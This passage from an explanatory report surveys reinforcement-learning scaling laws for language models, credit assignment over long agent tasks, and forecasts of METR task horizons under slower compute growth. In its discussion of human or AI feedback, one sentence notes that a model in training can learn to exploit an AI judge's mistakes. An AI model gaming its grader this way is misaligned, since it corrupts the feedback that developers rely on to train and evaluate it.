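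Other choices mainly affected speed. Dividing advantages by the spread of the group, by the spread of the whole batch or not at all gave similar results. Most ways of averaging the loss over tokens and answers also gave similar results, although averaging within each problem did slightly better. PipelineRL, a system that sends new weights to the chips generating answers as soon as the weights are ready, reached about the same ceiling sooner, partly because fewer chips sat idle. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so they count this speedup as better RL. If they measured compute in FLOP, the part of the gain that comes from less idling would disappear.

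The split between details that affect the ceiling and details that affect speed is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists the curriculum (the choice of which problems to practise when) among the details that mostly affect speed, but in the experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. The paper is also inconsistent about PipelineRL, describing its ceiling as similar in one place and higher in another.

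A second set of experiments, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run, gives more reason to doubt that any single choice has a fixed effect on the ceiling. The team started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time. Every ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the others, even without 32-bit arithmetic or CISPO, and the runs differed mostly in speed. Several of the choices probably protect against the same problem, unreliable ratios, so removing one does little while the others remain. However, the 32-bit layer helped again on Scout, which is a reason to keep it.

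The ceilings from the early experiments are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The simple recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits leave out the first 1,500, so its curve covers only a short stretch of training. Much of the instability came from answers that hit the length limit before finishing. Training usually broke down when these reached 10% to 15% of answers. ScaleRL avoids most of this by interrupting long answers with a sentence telling the model to stop thinking and give its solution.

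### Why compute can't make up for a low ceiling

Running a method for longer can make up for slow learning but not for a lower ceiling. For example, suppose two hypothetical methods both start at a score of 0.30 and have an exponent of 2. Method X has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Method Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
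|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.410 | 0.318 |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.455 |
| 8,000 | 0.517 | 0.548 |
| 16,000 | 0.519 | 0.592 |
| 100,000 | 0.520 | 0.610 |

A laboratory that stops its tests at 4,000 GPU-hours will choose method X. Method Y passes a score of 0.52 after about 6,300 GPU-hours and X never does, so Y's compute-equivalent gain over X is undefined above that score.

This may make the details of RL more important than most of the pretraining changes described earlier, which reduced the compute needed by some factor. Laboratories can also use small tests in a new way, by fitting the curve early and comparing ceilings instead of current scores, provided the runs are stable and have begun to level off.

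### Straight lines and S-curves

Some researchers describe RL with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. An S-curve is almost straight near its middle when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so early data often fit both laws. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the two laws on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute.

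The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the S-curve predicted it better. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note that Meta reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model in 2026, but those were gains in training scores. Straight-line gains can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%.

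A higher score per attempt doesn't always mean that a model can solve more problems. When the same team allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model often solved fewer of the mathematics problems than the original model. RL had made it more consistent on problems it could already solve, but it had lost some rare approaches that worked. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model could rarely solve, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A ceiling for the average score, such as ScaleRL's, can't show whether RL has increased or reduced the number of problems a model can solve.

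### How to divide the compute

A laboratory also has to decide how to spend its RL budget. The number of answers generated in a run equals the problems per batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, about a million answers allow 4,096 updates with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing a training budget in three language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, so the best number of attempts rose with the budget. It stopped rising at 512 on fairly easy problems and at a lower number on hard ones. The number of problems per batch mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

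They suggest that an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and that more attempts spread the improvement more evenly. The best number of attempts also depended on how many training problems there were. With 6,000 problems, 512 attempts worked best, but with only 500, the model overfitted at 512 attempts and did better with 256. ScaleRL had found that the number of attempts had almost no effect, but it tested only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch constant, so the two results don't conflict.

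Outside language models, researchers have found scaling laws that look more like those of pretraining. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). The best model size and batch size both followed power laws in compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. With a hundred times the compute, an agent should use about 7.5 times as much computation per frame and train on about 13 times as many frames, which is fairly close to Hoffmann's equal split.

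Average game scores were hard to predict, so the team had its agents play the same levels and ranked them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 230 points, so the larger run would beat the smaller one nearly 80% of the time. Scaling laws fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP overestimated the results at 10¹⁹ FLOP by only about 80 points.

The largest Craftax agent, which used an LSTM for memory, scored 54.0%. The best earlier agent used a transformer and scored 20.6%. This is not strong evidence that the choice of architecture doesn't matter, because the LSTM agent was trained on 34 times as many frames and nobody knows how a transformer would have done with the same compute.

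In Craftax, the team also found a reason to doubt that one law could cover every environment. Over part of the range, a smaller network did better than a larger one with the same compute. The agents were losing the ability to fight while they learned a more valuable skill, finding the entrance to the next level. They could reuse the capacity they had needed for fighting, so a larger network helped little at that stage.

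### The case for a plain recipe

If many of ScaleRL's choices overlap, a much simpler recipe might do nearly as well. The best evidence for this is *JustRL*, which trains two language models with 1.5 billion weights each. It uses ordinary GRPO with eight attempts per problem, a 0-or-1 reward and the higher upper limit from DAPO. The settings are the same for both models and don't change during training.

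| Starting model | Plain recipe | More complex recipe | Tokens used by the plain recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.87% | 53.08% (ProRL-V2, nine stages) | About half as many |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 64.32% | 63.81% (QuestA, with worked hints) | A little under half as many |

The scores are averages over nine mathematics tests. The differences in score are small, and the token counts are estimates, but the complex recipes clearly weren't worth the extra effort here.

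Two plausible additions made the plain recipe worse. With a penalty for very long answers, the first model's AIME score plateaued at 50% instead of about 55%. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered the plateau to 45%. In both cases the model soon stopped trying varied approaches. In ScaleRL, switching to a length penalty had left the plateau almost unchanged, so the effect of such a detail seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. However, AIME has only 30 questions a year, and each of these results comes from a single run.

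*JustRL* doesn't show that details are unimportant, because its recipe already includes one of DAPO's refinements and both starting models had already learned to reason from larger models. Its results also cover only small models and mathematics. They fit ScaleRL fairly well if stable training matters most. Once training is stable, further tricks add little and may do harm.

### Ord's objection

Even a good RL recipe may use compute inefficiently. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares training a reasoning model longer with RL to letting it write longer answers. Ord argues that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute per answer takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

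He derived this from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so RL compute would have to grow about 10,000 times (100²) to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer.

The factor is rounded. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies that RL needs about 4,300 times the compute to gain 60 points. Ord's second chart, which also covers OpenAI's o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold, which implies a factor of about 7,400. Both figures are based on points read off charts, and neither changes the argument much.

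Ord's check on later models is weaker. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score and was trained with about 10 times as much RL compute, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute it used, so Ord had to assume the tenfold increase that his rule requires. GPT-5 may also have had better pretraining.

If Ord is right, laboratories could scale up RL with little extra compute only because they had used so little for it before. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. When the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for its model Grok 4, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford. This estimate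 depends on a further conversion between pretraining and compute per answer, and one of his two sources for that conversion is a study of board games.

A company would still have reason to go somewhat beyond the point where RL and pretraining cost the same. If each costs one unit, using ten times as much RL adds a one-time cost of nine units. By Ord's rule, the company could get the same improvement by making answers about three times as long, which adds two units for every unit it spends on running the model. The RL is cheaper if the company would otherwise spend more than 4.5 units on running the model over its lifetime, which is plausible for a popular model.

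Ord's rule also describes a fixed method. OpenAI's curves don't show how much a better recipe could reduce the compute needed, and *JustRL* matched its rivals with about half the tokens. A twofold reduction is tiny beside a factor of 10,000, but a recipe that raises the limit on performance could matter more. Ord's broader conclusion, that longer answers are the main way left to turn compute into better results, also assumes that pretraining had stalled. Loss figures OpenAI later published suggest that its pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in previous years.

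### Does RL scale like pretraining?

Public evidence partly supports Amodei's statement that RL now scales the same way as pretraining. In both, performance can improve smoothly over a long run, and a curve fitted to the early part of the run can predict the rest.

ScaleRL's curves level off at a ceiling, but they describe one model trained on one set of problems, and pretraining has a limit under such conditions too. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion weights can't get below a loss of about 1.86 however much text it is trained on, compared with 1.69 for an infinitely large model. Pretraining kept improving because laboratories enlarged the model and the data together. RL might also keep improving with larger models and a growing supply of harder tasks, and Scout's higher ceiling is an encouraging sign.

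But the recipe seems to matter more in RL than in pretraining. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws let laboratories treat the pretraining method as more or less settled and concentrate on how much compute to use, whereas in ScaleRL's early experiments a change in numerical precision alone moved the performance ceiling by 9 points. Each further gain also takes far more compute in RL than in pretraining, if Ord's estimates are even roughly right.

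The evidence for RL also covers a much narrower range. Kaplan's trends held over more than six powers of ten. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions for language models at 2 to 3 times the compute used in the fit. The DeepMind team extrapolated a hundredfold, but worked only with games. Anthropic may have private results that go further, but Amodei gave none in the interview.

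## Credit assignment over long tasks

An AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Credit assignment means working out which of those actions helped or hurt the result. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, does little of this because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. How much that matters depends largely on the task horizon, the number of successive decisions a task requires.

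*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the task horizon from context length and memory, which people often confuse with it. Context length is how much text a model can attend to at once, and memory is whether information from one step or session is still available later. Answering a single question about a 300-page contract needs a long context but very few decisions. A 60-move chess game has a long horizon, but its record fits in a few lines. A shopping assistant that remembers a customer's nut allergy has memory even if all its tasks are short. A longer context lets an agent see everything it has done, but it doesn't show which of those actions the training algorithm should reinforce.

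### One mistake in fifty turns

Suppose an agent has to book a conference trip. It takes 50 turns, each with one action, such as a search or a click, and the website's response. In turns 1 to 11 it finds the venue and checks the traveller's budget. At turn 12 it notes the date as 3 June, but the conference starts on 3 July. In the remaining 38 turns it books a good hotel and a sensible flight for the wrong month. A checking program rejects the booking and gives a reward of 0.

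If two of eight attempts at this task succeed, GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes all 50 turns of this attempt less likely, including the 11 good ones before the mistake and the 38 competent ones after it. In a successful attempt, pointless turns become more likely for the same reason.

These errors cancel out over enough attempts. Successful and failed attempts both include finding the venue, so its rewards and penalties roughly balance, while only failed attempts include the wrong date. But a long task may need a great many attempts. For one attempt with T turns, GRPO changes the weights by roughly

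advantage × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where gₜ is the change that would make turn t more likely. For anyone trying to learn about turn 12, the other terms are mostly noise. Their random variations are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T, and averaging over n attempts divides it by n. A task ten times as long therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same precision. Each attempt also uses about ten times as many tokens, so the compute rises roughly a hundredfold.

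This calculation is too pessimistic for a real language model, which already gets most turns right and can apply what it learns about dates to other tasks. But it shows how better credit assignment and more compute can substitute for each other. A laboratory can make up for crude credit assignment with more attempts, but the number needed rises steeply with the length of the task.

### Discounting and value functions

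RL researchers have long reduced this noise by discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly less than 1. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004% of its value when γ is 0.99 and 37% when γ is 0.999. *Long-Term Credit Assignment via Model-Based Temporal Shortcuts* describes discounting as often necessary to make learning feasible, although it limits how far ahead a system can reason.

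Discounting can also misplace blame. If the penalty for the failed booking is −1 at turn 50 and the discount factor is 0.99, the harmless turn 49 receives −0.99, while turn 12, which caused the failure, receives only −0.68.

A value function, such as the second network that PPO trains, locates the mistake better. It estimates the future reward V(s) to expect from each state s, so a good one notices when the agent's prospects change. Temporal-difference learning then gives each step credit for the change:

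δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward received at that step. Suppose the trip's chance of success is 25% at the start, rises to 40% after turn 11, and falls to 2% when the agent notes the wrong date on turn 12. With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, turns 1 to 11 share a credit of +0.15, turn 12 gets −0.38, and the last 38 turns share −0.02. The total is −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.25 expected at the start. The method assigns the same total blame as before but puts nearly all of it on the mistake. It also reduces noise, because each step's credit depends only on its immediate result.

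The drawback is that the value network's estimates can be biased. If the network doesn't notice that the month is wrong, its estimate might climb to 0.9 as the bookings go through and fall to 0 only when the checking program rejects them. The last turn would then get almost all the blame, and extra attempts wouldn't help until the value network improved. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this bias as high on long tasks with sparse rewards. They add that a value network as large as the language model makes training unstable, apart from the memory it takes.

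Bengio, Richards and colleagues found that standard methods struggle when success depends on a few critical steps far apart in time. Their algorithm, ConSpec, learns from past attempts what these steps look like and gives the agent an extra reward when it reaches a similar one.

### OpenAI Five

Ordinary methods with a lot of compute have sometimes been enough to learn long tasks. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, made about 20,000 decisions for each character in a 45-minute game. It learned with PPO and a value function. During a 2018 training run, OpenAI gradually raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions a second, this lengthened the time over which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes.

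Many researchers had expected such long games to require a fundamentally new algorithm, so the result supports the view that compute matters most. But even with a discount factor of 0.9997, a victory 20,000 decisions away counts for only 0.25% of its full value. The system could still learn because OpenAI gave it smaller rewards during the game, such as for collecting gold or killing opponents. It also practised in a simulator that could run enormous numbers of games. Few office tasks have a running score or can be repeated so easily.

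### One bit per attempt

Even perfect credit assignment can't add information to a reward that contains very little. Toby Ord put numbers on this problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt passed provides, on average,

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

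A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model has a 50% chance of passing, and at most 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%. Over a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem, and a later version used about 23,000.

Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11. For most of a training run, the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. Those 3 bits are 30,000 times as much information per token as in the RL example.

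The gap widens as tasks get longer. The evaluation organisation METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including everything the model read. o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task of this length involves about a million tokens of output. Training on such tasks with a pass-or-fail reward would then provide on the order of a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

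Bits are a poor measure of how useful a training signal is, even though the arithmetic is sound. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers during its RL run, so its correctness reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies the same amount in 1.8 million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels. Adding that much text to pretraining would not have noticeably improved the model's mathematics, yet the RL run made it about five times as accurate on AIME problems. Pretraining had already given the model most of the necessary skills, and the reward only had to indicate which ones to use.

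Ord discusses this weakness. Much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while information about success at a task is almost always relevant. His figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

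Ord suggests that the shortage of information mainly reduces the breadth of what a system learns. RL can make a system extremely good at one game or type of problem, while pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody was targeting. For example, training DeepMind's early Atari agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If Ord is right, RL with outcome rewards can keep raising scores on the tasks labs choose while producing fewer unexpected abilities. That is plausible, but he presents it as a guess, and measuring bits per token can't establish it.

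Agents could also learn from more than the final result. In the trip example, the websites return many pages of text, but RL normally trains only on the agent's own words. A laboratory could train the agent to predict those pages too, so the one-bit limit applies only to training on the final result.

### Finding the important turns

Researchers have recently proposed many ways to assign credit more precisely to the actions of language-model agents without training a value network. Most are additions to GRPO, and they differ in how they identify the turns that affected the outcome.

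Tan's team developed HCAPO, which shows the model the result of a successful attempt and scores each earlier action by the probability the model now assigns to it. Actions that score above the attempt's average get more credit, and those below it get less. If five actions score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.3, so HCAPO doubles the first action's credit and reduces that of the three with 0.2 by a third.

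In theory, each action's score should be compared with how likely the action was before the model knew the result. That comparison is difficult in practice, so HCAPO compares the score with the attempt's average instead. An obvious action, such as opening the store's home page, can therefore get extra credit just because it was already likely.

**Measuring progress at each tool call.** Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, turn a frozen copy of the original model into a value function. After every search or other tool call, they check how well the frozen model can predict the correct answer from what the agent has found so far. They measure the remaining gap d from its average log-probability for the answer and give the tool call a credit of

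δ = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Suppose the gap starts at 4 and four tool calls leave it at 4, 2, 2 and 0.5 in turn. Their credits are 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.39. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless searches. But a search may find only a link, with the answer appearing when the agent opens the page. TRACE therefore passes some of the later credit back to earlier calls. It also keeps GRPO's outcome reward.

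TRACE uses more information than a pass-or-fail reward because the text of a correct answer carries more than one bit. This is useful for questions with short, definite answers, but the method would be much harder to apply to writing software or planning a marketing campaign, where many different results could be correct.

An older method, GiGPO, finds moments when several attempts reached the same situation and compares what happened afterwards. This step-level comparison gives more precise credit than comparing whole attempts, but it may involve only a few cases. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines both kinds of comparison. The more surprising a turn is relative to the rest of the attempt, the more weight GACA gives to the step-level comparison. A turn of average surprise gets 75% of its credit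 from that comparison, and one at least twice as surprising gets all of it.

**Comparing the turns that agents cite.** *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent summarise its work whenever its context fills up and cite the turns that provided important evidence. The algorithm compares these citations across attempts at the same question. A turn receives extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do, and extra blame if failed attempts cite it repeatedly and no successful ones do. If both kinds of attempt cite it, it receives neither. This comparison prevents an agent from collecting extra credit by citing everything.

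The published results use different baselines. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, WebShop simulates an online store, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that require repeated searches of a fixed collection of documents. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Model | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | ALFWorld | GRPO | 77.6 → 91.4 |
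| HCAPO | Same | WebShop | GRPO | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| TRACE | Qwen3, 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | Model before RL | 7.2 → 35.6 |
| TRACE | Qwen3, 30 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | Model before RL | 8.4 → 42.6 |
| GACA | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | Published GRPO result | 72.8 → 96.9 |
| GACA | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | WebShop | Published GRPO result | 66.1 → 83.6 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3, 8 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | Strongest other RL method | +8.5 points |
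| Self-Credit | Qwen3, 32 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | Strongest other RL method | +5.6 points |

The TRACE figures are the least informative about credit assignment, because ordinary RL would probably have raised the untrained models' scores too. GACA's gain over GRPO also overstates the effect of credit assignment. When its developers trained the small model in their own setup with whole-attempt credit alone, it scored 85.9% on ALFWorld, 13 points above the published GRPO result. Longer training and reporting the best checkpoint probably account for much of that difference. A fixed, equal mixture of the two kinds of credit added 7 points, and adjusting the mixture for each turn added about 4 more.

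That last step seems to depend on choosing the right turns, since randomly shuffling the weights within each attempt reduced the score from 96.9% to 88.5%. But the developers trained only one model of each size, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

Self-Credit has a fairer baseline but only 83 test questions. Its leads of 8.5 and 5.6 points are about seven and five questions. For a model that gets half of the 83 questions right, the standard error is about 5.5 points. The gains are more believable because they appear at both model sizes and on two other search tests, but their exact size is uncertain.

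### When nearly every attempt fails

Comparing successful and failed attempts doesn't help when there are no successes. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Early in training, 96.5% of its attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no successful attempt. GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Yet human annotators and a strong language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal, such as completing part of the task.

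Zhang and colleagues use that information by having a language model write criteria for each type of task before training. During training, an action earns credit if it reveals relevant facts or completes a necessary step, and loses credit if the environment can't execute it. This works when someone can list the useful intermediate steps in advance, which is easier for heating a potato in ALFWorld than for open-ended research.

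Another approach shortens the task. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, start the agent near the end of a successful example, where only a few actions remain. Once it can finish reliably from there, they move the starting point further back. The agent then only has to learn how to reach a situation it can already handle. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. It requires successful examples and an environment that can start partway through a task.

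All of these tests are small by frontier standards. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and WebShop usually 15, and the largest model has 32 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. ALFWorld is also nearly solved, so methods can no longer differ much on it. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Tencent contributed to three of the papers, so large companies are interested. But frontier laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether their released models rely on anything similar.

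### Is a solution necessary?

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University who also worked on ConSpec, said in an interview about the limits of scaling that AI systems of the time couldn't connect an action with an outcome that arrives a month later. His example was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent that explores at random dies almost immediately. Researchers at Uber made progress by letting the agent return to a promising point and explore from there. According to the interviewer, Richards was mostly discussing his lab's research and didn't explicitly argue that the problem makes powerful AI hard to build.

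Readers nevertheless disagreed about what his remarks implied. One thought Uber's success in 2018 showed the problem was already solved. But Uber's method mainly helps an agent find a reward in the first place. It also relies on returning to earlier points in a game, whereas a company can't go back in time to try a different hiring decision.

Another reader, apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, agreed that RL mostly can't assign credit over long periods when it starts from scratch. He doubted that powerful AI needs this ability, and suggested three ways around it:

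- People or other AI systems could say which actions were useful, so the agent wouldn't have to wait for the final result.
- Developers could supervise the model's reasoning directly.
- Ordinary pretraining on a sufficiently hard task might teach a model to plan. People don't learn long-term planning by trial and error either.

The first two approaches rely on whoever gives the feedback to assign credit. This works if a judge can recognise a good intermediate step. It helps less with a research project whose early steps look equally reasonable to an expert, and a model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

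The third suggestion has more support. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed trips can already predict that a wrong date will ruin a trip, so it doesn't need 10,000 failed bookings to learn this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learned from outcome rewards alone, even though its answers were thousands of tokens long and every token in an answer received the same credit. This suggests that crude credit assignment isn't always a barrier at that length. Mathematics is an easy case, though, because the model can go back and correct an error, and most of the tokens it writes aren't separate decisions.

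METR's measurements show that agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR had added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. These figures measure human working time, not the number of decisions a task requires. Chen and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the trend carries over to messier work outside the tests.

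This growth is evidence against the claim that agents can't handle long tasks without a breakthrough in credit assignment. It doesn't show whether laboratories solved credit assignment, avoided the problem through pretraining and better feedback, or used enough compute to overcome it. Some of the improvement may also come from the software around the model. Chen and colleagues report that this software, which runs the model's tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps, often limits how long a task the model can complete.

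A laboratory could separate these causes by training copies of one model on tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 decisions, with compute and the surrounding software held fixed. At each length, it would train one copy with whole-attempt credit and another with step-level credit. If the advantage of step-level credit grew with the number of decisions, the difficulty Richards described would become more serious as laboratories attempt longer projects. If the advantage stayed small, Shah's doubts would look justified.

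## What the claim implies for forecasts, and whether a new way of learning is needed

If AI progress depends mainly on compute, a forecaster can project the growth of compute to estimate dates for future advances. How far to trust those dates depends on which reading of the claim is true.

On the any-architecture reading, a worse design only delays progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory whose design needs ten times the compute is about 20 months behind. On the threshold reading, growth in compute can predict when AI will manage a task only if today's designs are capable of the abilities it requires. The margin reading concerns where the next dollar does the most good, and a slowdown in compute growth could make it false. If a shortage of electricity kept laboratories from adding chips, they would have more reason to spend on better designs.

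### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They reason as follows:

1. The horizon is a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They estimate the exponent at 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.
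2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments.
3. Training and experiments take roughly constant shares of a laboratory's compute. If the growth rate of total compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

The second step treats compute as the only input to research, so more researchers, human or artificial, wouldn't help without more chips. When the team included human researchers as an input too, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

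To check the first step, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. The horizon followed a power law in compute fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on that trend. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

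These dates are probably too late, because they are based on a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and METR's later figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply a doubling about every five months. The faster growth also casts doubt on the rule if compute growth didn't speed up at the same time, because something else, perhaps RL, must then have helped. Outsiders can't easily check whether compute growth sped up, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

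A worked example shows how much the forecast depends on the second step. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every five months while compute grows fourfold a year. Then, from January 2028, compute growth slows to doubling each year. A working month has 160 hours and a working year has 2,000. In the middle column, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the team's estimate for the recent past. The last column uses the team's proportional rule.

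| Task length | Compute keeps growing fourfold | Compute slows, algorithms don't | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | August 2027 | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| One year | February 2029 | July 2029 | April 2030 |
| Ten years | July 2030 | June 2031 | January 2033 |

The slowdown doesn't change the date for month-long tasks, which falls before the slowdown starts, and it delays the longest tasks most. About two-thirds of the delay in the last column comes from assuming that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. None of these dates is a serious prediction, since even the starting figure of 16 hours is only a lower bound.

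### Would algorithmic progress slow down too?

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect the longer delay. In the model above, laboratories need compute to find better algorithms. Gundlach's team argue that laboratories also need it to benefit from algorithms they already have.

Their first premise is that most of the efficiency gained by 2023, including the transformer's 72% share, came from changes that help more as compute grows. Their second is that future gains will be of the same kind. If both hold, a limit on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation would also slow algorithmic progress. Good ideas would also be harder to spot, because a method that helps greatly in a huge run may look useless or even harmful in the small runs that researchers can afford to repeat.

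The Chinchilla correction is a good example of an idea that was hard to spot. Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's gave similar results in small runs, and Byrnes suggests that Kaplan's error lasted two years partly because finding it took many large runs. The transformer is a poorer example because its advantage over the LSTM was already large in the smallest models that Gundlach's team compared, so a test using little compute would have revealed it.

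Their experiments also weaken the second premise. The post-2017 changes to the transformer that they tested gave about the same gain at every scale, so laboratories could keep finding and using such refinements without any growth in compute. The argument applies mainly to rare, large changes, which Gundlach's team expect to produce most future progress. If they are right, it would be wrong to forecast algorithmic progress with a smooth curve, because long periods of small refinements would alternate with sudden, unpredictable jumps.

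### What automated research could change

AI systems that do research could speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data look like the kind an automated researcher could find by repeatedly changing the data filter, training a small model and checking its score. The experiments in *DataComp-LM* support him, since the ranking of datasets in small runs mostly held in larger ones. Trial and error also suits RL settings when a run is stable enough for its early results to predict its later ones, although a single test in the ScaleRL study could take 16,000 GPU-hours.

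Changes whose benefit appears only at scale are much harder to automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes more. This uneven help could produce a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one of them 10 times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.8. If AI makes it 1,000 times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of only about 2, because the other process still costs as much as before.

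In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of which change to try next. They used RL to train a model with 27 billion weights to propose changes to another model's architecture, objective or optimizer. Each full test of a proposal meant training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens, which took about 45 GPU-hours. The RL run would have needed 25,600 such tests, which was far too expensive at more than $16 million.

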